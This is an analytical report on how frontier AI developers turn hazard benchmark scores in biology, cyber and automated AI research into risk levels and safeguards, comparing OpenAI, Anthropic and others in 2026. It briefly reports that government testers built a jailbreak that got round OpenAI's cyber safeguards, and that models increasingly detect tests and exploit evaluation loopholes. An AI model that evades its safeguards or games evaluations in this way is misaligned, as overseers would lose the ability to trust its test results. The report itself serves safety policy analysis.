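# Whether common hazard benchmarks help without shared capability thresholds

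## What are hazard benchmarks, capability thresholds and required safeguards?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. The tests cover biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A *hazard benchmark* is a test of this kind that uses the same tasks and scoring rule for every model. Several companies now run some of the same hazard benchmarks, but each company decides which results count as dangerous and what it must do in response.

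Two releases from 2026 show how much those decisions can differ. OpenAI and Reflection AI both used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio asks questions about laboratory problems. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a score of 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model. OpenAI compared that with a cut-off of 31%, treated the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and added extra filters. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported a score of 52% for Beam, the company's first open model. Reflection rated the biological risk "Limited" and published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

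OpenAI used a 350-question version of the test with images, while Reflection used the 107 text-only questions from a newer release. In SecureBio's own run, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.5%, even closer to Beam's score. On either version, the model scored about two and a half times as high as human virologists, who averaged 22.1% on the full test and 21.1% on the text-only part. The size of the score does not explain the two companies' decisions.

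### From a score to a safeguard

A benchmark score doesn't commit a developer to do anything unless the developer has set a *trigger*, a test result it treats as showing that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI's trigger on the virology test is 31%, rounded up from the 30.8% scored by the expert at the 78th percentile in a study of 36 virologists.

The trigger stands in for a *capability threshold*, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, one of many in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is roughly the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. No one can measure that directly, so developers have to use test results as a proxy. OpenAI calls its 31% an "indicative threshold", which is easy to confuse with the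 capability threshold, but it is a test score rather than a measure of what a person could do with the model's help.

The developer then uses judgement to weigh the results and give the model a *risk level*, such as OpenAI's "High" or "Critical". For example, OpenAI ran four tests for the High level in biology. The best of its new models exceeded the trigger on three of them. On the fourth, which tested repairing published laboratory protocols, it scored 43.5%, below the trigger of 54%. OpenAI still rated the models High.

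A model's risk level determines its *required safeguards*, which are the security, access and misuse protections that the developer has promised at that level. For GPT-5.6 Sol they included classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer midway, live scanning of certain conversations, and a programme that reserves the most sensitive abilities for trusted defenders. Higher levels bring tighter limits. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its first "Critical" rating to Astra, for its cyber abilities, and restricted access to the most powerful of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The published policy that connects benchmarks, thresholds and safeguards is called a *frontier safety framework*.

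Reflection has a framework too, with different things in the same places.

| Link in the chain | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Beam (Reflection AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Virology score | 55.5% | 52% |
| Trigger | 31%, about the 80th percentile of experts | No fixed score; comparison with 12 other open models |
| Capability threshold | Meaningful help to a novice in making a known threat | A material change in the threat, relative to comparable open models |
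| Risk level | High | Limited |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, live filters, restricted access to sensitive abilities | Trained refusals; weights open to all |

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, describes Reflection's method as a relative assessment, in which the developer checks whether a new model is more capable than an older one that was safe enough to release. OpenAI's virology test is closer to what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, which checks for a particular skill that experts think keeps novices from making a weapon. The Forum's example of a relative assessment uses an older model already judged safe, but Reflection simply compared Beam with the open models in circulation. The highest scorer among them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, reached 56.4% on the virology test.

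SecureBio also has a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts when Reflection AI ran the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% on the same test, run after the model's limited release in June. The two models refused at similar rates but differed in their *release condition*, meaning who can use a model and how, from staff only to fully downloadable weights. OpenAI runs its model on servers it controls and can tighten a filter or cut off a user. As the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out, releasing a model's weights permanently removes those options, because users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that no one monitors.

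Developers can agree on one of these steps and differ on the next. OpenAI and Reflection used the same test but had little else in common. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies had similar capability thresholds for biology, both concerning people with basic technical training, but each company chose its own evidence for whether a model had crossed them. Two companies could also adopt the same threshold but respond differently, one with filters and the other with refusals that a user can remove. "Standardisation" may therefore mean a common test, a common threshold or common safeguards, and agreeing on a test does not establish the other two.

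Government testing has already found a gap between a model's capabilities and its safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model's cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models CAISI tested.

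### Kinds of test

Question sets take fewer resources to run than other kinds of hazard benchmark. Each item in the virology test offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. This strict scoring is probably part of why experts score so low. A question set measures what a model knows, and Reflection AI cautions that a good score does not show that anyone could carry out the laboratory work.

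Many suites therefore add agent tasks, in which the model has to finish a job of several steps using a computer and some tools. Question sets and agent tasks can rank models very differently, so anyone who wants a common test has to choose between them. Among 13 open models, for example, Beam came first on a question set about dangerous human pathogens and eleventh on both of SecureBio's DNA-design tasks.

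In cyber security, the most demanding common tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a mock corporate network with a 32-step path through it. CAISI reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, got to step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models got to step 28.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) considers this range the best public proxy for the multi-step ability that the companies' cyber thresholds describe, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

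Trials with people come closest to measuring what most thresholds describe. They measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the standard design, in which one group uses the model, a control group uses only web search, and the researchers compare how far each gets.

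Reflection AI ran a small trial of this sort with 20 people who had no scientific training. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, on paper only. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and a single Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection calls the result not statistically significant and concludes only that neither model gave novices material help. Because the trial had no group without AI, it could compare the two models but could not measure uplift in the ordinary sense, and the conclusion about novices has to rest on the number of zeros.

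Trials like this are slow and need expert graders, so a suite that every developer can run on every model will consist mostly of question sets, agent tasks and ranges.

### Elicitation

All of these scores depend on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model may look safe only because its elicitation was weak.

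Some trivial formatting details can change scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without an answer format that its developer recommends. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and that the scoring software treated those answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this with every model, but a tester who missed the problem would have understated the affected models' ability.

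Refusals have a much larger effect. A model that declines to answer gets no credit, although a user who got round the refusal would get the answer. OpenAI has a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory know-how with a trigger of 80%. Its earlier model GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as failures, which is below the trigger, and 83.8% when they counted as correct, which is above it. Two developers with the same test and trigger could therefore reach opposite results if they had not also agreed on how to count refusals.

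The more thorough approach is to test a version that does not refuse. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task about getting past DNA suppliers' screening, the launch version refused outright, while a variant without guardrails or learned refusals set a new record. This is the more realistic test for open models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Before Thinking Machines released its Inkling models with open weights in 2026, it retrained copies to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these copies stayed comparable to existing open models on dangerous tasks.

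The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes low scores harder to trust, whoever ran the test, and better prompting may not fix the problem.

### Where the thresholds came from

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed tying safeguards to dangerous abilities, and Anthropic piloted the first such policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish frameworks and to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, but each company sets its own thresholds.

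By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, by METR's count, and California had passed a law that would require large developers to publish one from January 2026. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full ability in testing, a notable gap because scores depend heavily on elicitation. The frameworks did affect releases. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, without proof that the models were dangerous, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.

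### What the disagreement is about

Some see common measurement as useful even without agreed thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, benchmarks let people compare results across models and over time, which helps governments and rival developers. UK AISI has used a shared set of 70 narrow cyber tests to compare open and closed models. Import AI (2026) reports that the institute found recent open models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use this estimate to plan, and no developer had to change its framework to produce it.

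Anterola and colleagues think this is inadequate because companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification, and a company with a weak or unverifiable trigger puts pressure on the others to match it. They want a shared way of measuring and a *common floor*, a minimum trigger for every developer that any developer may make stricter. For misuse, they would base the floor on *expected harm*, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does.

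*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also notes that companies often don't say whether their thresholds assume a novice or an expert attacker. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when developers judge a model by what it adds to a shifting baseline, total risk can rise unnoticed. Beam's rating could have this problem, since each open model raises the baseline for the next. The counterargument is that withholding one model does little good when similar ones can already be downloaded.

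A third view is that decisions should not rest on a fixed score. Microsoft's framework, in the passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds because they leave room for different models and contexts while the science is young. Thinking Machines goes further by making release depend on conditions outside the model as well, including how well defenders have prepared. A model too risky to release today could therefore become acceptable later with the same score. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, or what should stop one.

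## How do developers turn test results into risk levels today?

Developers turn test results into risk levels mostly by judgement. Executives decide whether a model fits a description, usually a sentence or two long, in the company's framework. These descriptions differ between companies, and Anthropic has rewritten one of its own after conceding that many models already met it if it was read literally.

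Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's 2026 ratings use the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy dates from September 2025. The wording below for Meta, Microsoft and xAI is as METR collected it in December 2025. Of the twelve policies published by then, only those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds.

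The table condenses the three main developers' wording. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind columns draw on the comparison by Anterola and colleagues and METR's collection. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
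| Biology and chemistry, upper threshold | Can stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | None |
| Cyber | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and runs novel attacks from a high-level goal | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
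| Automated AI research | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Tracked as "AI self-improvement" | Tracked as "machine learning R&D" |

Anthropic's cyber cell is empty because the company has not set a threshold for cyber abilities. In version 2.2 of its policy, it wrote that advanced cyber abilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, but no result obliges it to act. This mattered in April 2026, when its model and OpenAI's were given the same cyber test.

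The February rewrite also weakened the link between Anthropic's thresholds and its safeguards. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy separately lists, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot follow the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

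### Ability, help or harm

The thresholds differ in substance as well as wording. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. Its High threshold in biology and Anthropic's lower biology threshold describe how much the model helps a person. Google DeepMind's thresholds also require that this help increase expected harm.

These differences can lead developers to different verdicts on the same model. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cyber if it can attack a reasonably hardened company network from start to finish without help. Google DeepMind's assessors would also have to judge whether attackers would use that ability often enough, and do enough damage with it, to cause severe additional harm. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold while falling short of Google DeepMind's.

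To judge how much a model helps or how much harm it adds, developers need a baseline for what would have happened without it. OpenAI's baseline for biology is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the first widely used chatbots, but it states no baseline for its cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for its upper biology threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and it gives none for the lower one. Meta looks at whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, which suggests a comparison with everything else an attacker could use.

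The baseline year matters a good deal because advice that a good 2023 model already gave counts as new help against OpenAI's baseline but not against Anthropic's. Fixed years at least prevent the baseline from gradually shifting, as it does under Reflection AI's method.

### Three verdicts in biology

OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow from the outside because the company publishes its triggers next to its scores, in the documents that accompany each model. After the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Preparedness Framework itself contains almost nothing about which evaluations count. OpenAI therefore based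 the High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol's generation of models, which passed at most three of the four triggers, on its judgement of the evidence rather than on a pass mark it had committed to.

That judgement has mattered more since April 2025, when OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* cut the company's risk levels to two. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The earlier framework had a "medium" level, and METR records that OpenAI placed o1-preview and o1-mini there because they could help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats. Without that level, a borderline model must be rated either High or below every threshold.

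Anthropic relies less on any single score. According to METR, the company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running uplift trials with novices, checking how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and measuring its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. In April 2026 it kept that classification for Claude Opus 4.7, but acknowledged in the model's system card that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anterola and colleagues, who quote the card, say that Anthropic considers the threshold too loosely specified.

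Anthropic had the opposite problem with its upper threshold, which then covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help of this kind if the wording was taken literally. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold, because a literal reading missed the risk the policy was meant to address. It said it would probably change the wording, and it released version 3.3 of the policy in May.

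The present wording makes one part of the upper threshold harder to reach and another easier. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds, for a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The older text required only significant help. However, the weapon's potential consequences now need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, while the older text required damage far beyond that. Anthropic announced the change in advance and gave a reason, but an outside auditor who applied the April text as written to the same test results would have reached the opposite conclusion from the company's.

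Under Anthropic's current policy, its specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

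Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biology threshold. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each treated a model as having crossed their own. Google DeepMind's threshold requires an increase in expected harm, so its assessors could have accepted that the model helps novices and still concluded that it fell short. The different results therefore don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was weaker or that Google DeepMind was more lenient.

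### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not shown that the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold.

A developer that acts only on proof of danger needs tests that can show danger, which in biology means trials with people, while one that acts when it can't rule danger out needs tests that can show safety. A cheap question set can sometimes do that. If a model cannot answer basic questions about growing a virus, it probably cannot coach a novice through the work. Once the model answers them well, the test can no longer show safety, and the developer has to find a harder one or accept the higher rating. OpenAI used its biology and cyber tests of GPT-5.5 this way to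 rule out the Critical level.

The strongest case so far comes from cyber security. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It then ran more evaluations, and on 1 September it said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. Because OpenAI took precautions before it was sure, it had more than three weeks to prepare safeguards before it judged the danger to be real.

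Anthropic has not replaced its provisional finding on the lower biology threshold with a firm one in the same way, and carried it over from Opus 4 to Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost a year later. I would not read much into that, since proof would require trials that few people want to run, but it means that "high" may describe either a model with a demonstrated ability or one whose developer was unsure. Two companies could adopt the same threshold, see the same scores and still disagree on the risk level because one tolerates more doubt.

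### A threshold no single model can meet

Test results are harder to turn into a risk level for automated AI research, because Anthropic's threshold there depends partly on facts about the company. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

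Anthropic defines the second situation as a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double progress.

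The definition has changed several times. In March 2025 Anthropic split the category into two levels, one for models that could automate entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it reported in its policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level. Anthropic (2026) added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So, as another precaution, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model regardless of the verdict. Later that month version 3.0 of the policy introduced a threshold based on compressing two years of progress into one, and version 3.1 clarified that this referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

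In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing dated 10 November, in which the company said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because a doubling counts if Anthropic either observes or expects it.

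METR had examined the same question with unusual access to the company. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This measure is close to the threshold but not identical, because last year's pace may already have included substantial help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

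A shared set of research tasks can show how well a model does research, and developers could compare those scores. But a standard test would not have settled whether a company's progress has doubled, because that depends on its staff, computing power and past record, and the evidence is commercially sensitive. Other developers' versions of the automated research category may be easier to test. Meta's framework does not cover it, and Microsoft includes it under "advanced autonomy".

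### Putting the number in the policy

A developer can also write the benchmark and a threshold score into its framework. An outsider can then check the result without having to trust an executive's interpretation of a word like "meaningful". METR found in December 2025 that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers.

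The arrangement is weaker than it first appears because xAI says only that it "may utilize" the thresholds and metrics in its framework. xAI and Magic were also the only developers with capability thresholds that had not committed to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in testing. Elicitation matters most when the outcome depends on a number, as with GPT-5.4 and its refusals.

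Anthropic's first policy shows another difficulty with fixing tests in advance. It listed placeholder tasks for measuring a model's autonomy. Anthropic later used tasks it considered better, and in an October 2024 review it had to report the switch as a possible departure from the policy. It also disclosed in that review that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

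Anthropic has since gone much further towards relying on safety arguments. It now says that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument that their models are safe. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured, evidence-based documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that OpenAI was working on a framework for this.

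A written argument can include evidence that a fixed score would miss, which is useful while the tests are changing so quickly. But written arguments are harder to compare across developers. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". OpenAI's current practice in biology seems a reasonable compromise. OpenAI publishes a number with each model, so readers can see when the company departs from it, but can replace a test that has become too easy without rewriting the framework. However, OpenAI chooses both the test and the number, so they constrain only OpenAI.

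### How far biology has converged

Developers seem closest to a common threshold in biology. The Frontier Model Forum sees them converging on "non-expert uplift", meaning that a model helps someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon.

The published policies give this claim some support, because companies with quite different businesses wrote them separately and still worry about similar people. OpenAI refers to novices with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic to people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory biology experience. Magic refers to a "non-expert malicious actor", and Meta to small groups with low or moderate skills.

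They agree on much less about that person's situation. Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources and does not mention expertise. Of Microsoft's four levels, High covers a medium-skilled person making a known weapon, and Critical, the top level, covers a low-skilled person doing the same. OpenAI puts its novice at High. Anthropic requires a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", while OpenAI requires only a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic requires the help to be "significant", and OpenAI requires it to be "meaningful". Neither defines its term with a figure, and only OpenAI names a baseline at this level.

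Anterola and colleagues call the convergence "only textual" for reasons like these. They still think biology's lower threshold is easier to harmonise than most, but they would rather build on something measured than on shared vague phrasing. They seem right to me, and the Opus 4.7 system card is the best evidence. Anthropic wrote the sentence, had run the tests and knew the model better than anyone else, yet it still found the lower threshold hard to judge. A second company that adopted the sentence word for word would face the same difficulty and could easily reach the opposite judgment.

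## What happened when two developers' models took the same cyber test?

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the same cyber test, run by the same government institute, and scored about the same. OpenAI, which had a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, released its model to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic, which had no such threshold, gave its model to about fifty organisations. Anterola and colleagues use the case to argue for a common threshold. The case gives their argument some support, but Anthropic restricted access more than OpenAI did, despite having no threshold.

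### The test

The test was The Last Ones, a chain of 32 steps that runs from scouting a mock company network to taking it over completely. The attacker starts with access to the network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish the test. The institute reports how many steps a model completes on average and how many of its runs reach the end.

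Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget limits how long the model can keep trying. Anterola and colleagues cite score gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes within 100 million tokens might finish with more.

The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because it had no active defenders or defensive tools and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to them. It reached nearly the same conclusion about GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

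### The scores

No model had finished the range before April. Among models released in February, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 11. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both averaged around 22, according to The Decoder, and both sometimes finished. Published counts of finished runs vary, so the gap between those two models depends on which counts are compared.

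| Comparison | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's April reports | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Institute's May report | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |
| Pairing used by Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues compare an April score for GPT-5.5 with a May score for Mythos Preview. They mention that the May score, 6 of 10, comes from a more recent evaluation, but not that it comes from a different version of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the AI Security Institute had received a newer checkpoint, or later snapshot, of the model. The May score also came too late to influence how either company released its model in April. OpenAI's system card gives a different score for GPT-5.5, 1 of 10, published a week before the institute reported 2 of 10.

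The April results look like a tie, since ten runs are too few to separate scores this close. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a result of 2 of 10 is compatible with a true completion rate from about 3% to 56%. Even the widest gap in the table, 6 against 2, could easily be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.17 on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. On the institute's expert-level tasks, which each test one skill, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, by 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

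In May, the newer Mythos Preview became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber security, but below "Critical", and made it generally available. One automated monitor picked out conversations about cyber security, and a second, slower one judged whether to block the answer. OpenAI limited the riskiest work, such as searching for software flaws at scale, to members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, who must verify their identity.

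The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way around these safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's response a "functioning threshold commitment", in which a test result clearly crossed a trigger set in advance. But finishing The Last Ones cannot have been the reason OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 High, and neither ever finished it. OpenAI also ran 15 simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 14 of them and GPT-5.4 on 11, but the system card gives no score on these that would separate High from a lower level. OpenAI added protections for GPT-5.5 because it was more capable than the earlier models,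 though its rating was the same as theirs.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic started using an early version of Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. It announced the model on 7 April and offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing rather than putting it on general sale. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

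Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. It reported in the system card that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. The company judged that broad access could speed up attacks as well as defence. It added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Under its policy, Anthropic formally assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. But the policy had no category for the ability that had led the company to hold the model back.

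Anthropic later widened access in stages. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in October it moved to three tiers of verified access for security professionals, which also covered later models.

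### Did the missing threshold explain the difference?

Anterola and colleagues argue that the same underlying capability led to different responses because one company had a formal cyber threshold and the other did not. They are right that no protocol in Anthropic's policy applied, as Anthropic's footnote confirms. But someone who had read both policies in March and then seen the scores would probably have expected Anthropic's model, Mythos, to be more widely available than GPT-5.5. Instead, when the institute published its GPT-5.5 results on 30 April, the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already generally available, which Mythos was not.

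The two models probably also differed in underlying capability. They were level on the range, but the range does not measure everything that worried the two companies. Anthropic said Mythos Preview could turn newly found flaws in major software into working attacks without help. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of computing time to attempt something similar against well-protected software, and the model did not produce a complete working attack. Each company ran its own, different test, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, though its lead in finding flaws was less clear.

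OpenAI's Critical threshold describes this kind of ability. Mythos Preview may therefore have been closer to Critical than GPT-5.5 was, despite the tie on the range, and Anthropic may have restricted it more because it was more dangerous. But the research group Epoch AI reported in June that sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks and its release had not led to a catastrophe.

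The two responses were also more alike than the number of users suggests, because both companies reserved the sensitive abilities for people they had vetted. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws, work of the kind that OpenAI reserved for Trusted Access members. The main difference was that OpenAI gave everyone else a filtered model, while Anthropic gave them no access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's October tiers brought it closer to OpenAI's arrangement by offering verified professionals weaker filters, but Anthropic did not adopt a cyber threshold.

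Anthropic's policy lacked predictability. It would have permitted a general release in April, and it set no capability or safeguard threshold for each expansion of access. Outsiders could see what Anthropic chose to do but had no rule to hold it to. Anterola and colleagues propose a floor that would have created such a rule by requiring stronger safeguards whenever a model reliably completes the range. It might not have changed much that month, since both companies were already restricting the most dangerous uses.

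The timing of the two releases seems a better argument for a common rule. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Anthropic could control who used its own model, but not how soon the public would get a similar one or how good that model's filters would be.

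This pair of models shows that a developer without a threshold isn't always the laxer one. But one pair is too few to infer how developers behave on average. We also can't infer what Anthropic would have done with a cyber threshold, because the companies differed in too many other ways, including what they had learned from their own tests and which of them released first.

An earlier pair of models fits the argument for thresholds better. In February, Opus 4.6 got further through the range than GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet OpenAI had to protect GPT-5.3-Codex against cyber misuse because it had rated the model High, while Anthropic's policy didn't require the same for Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have protected the model anyway.

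### A harder range, and a "Critical" rating

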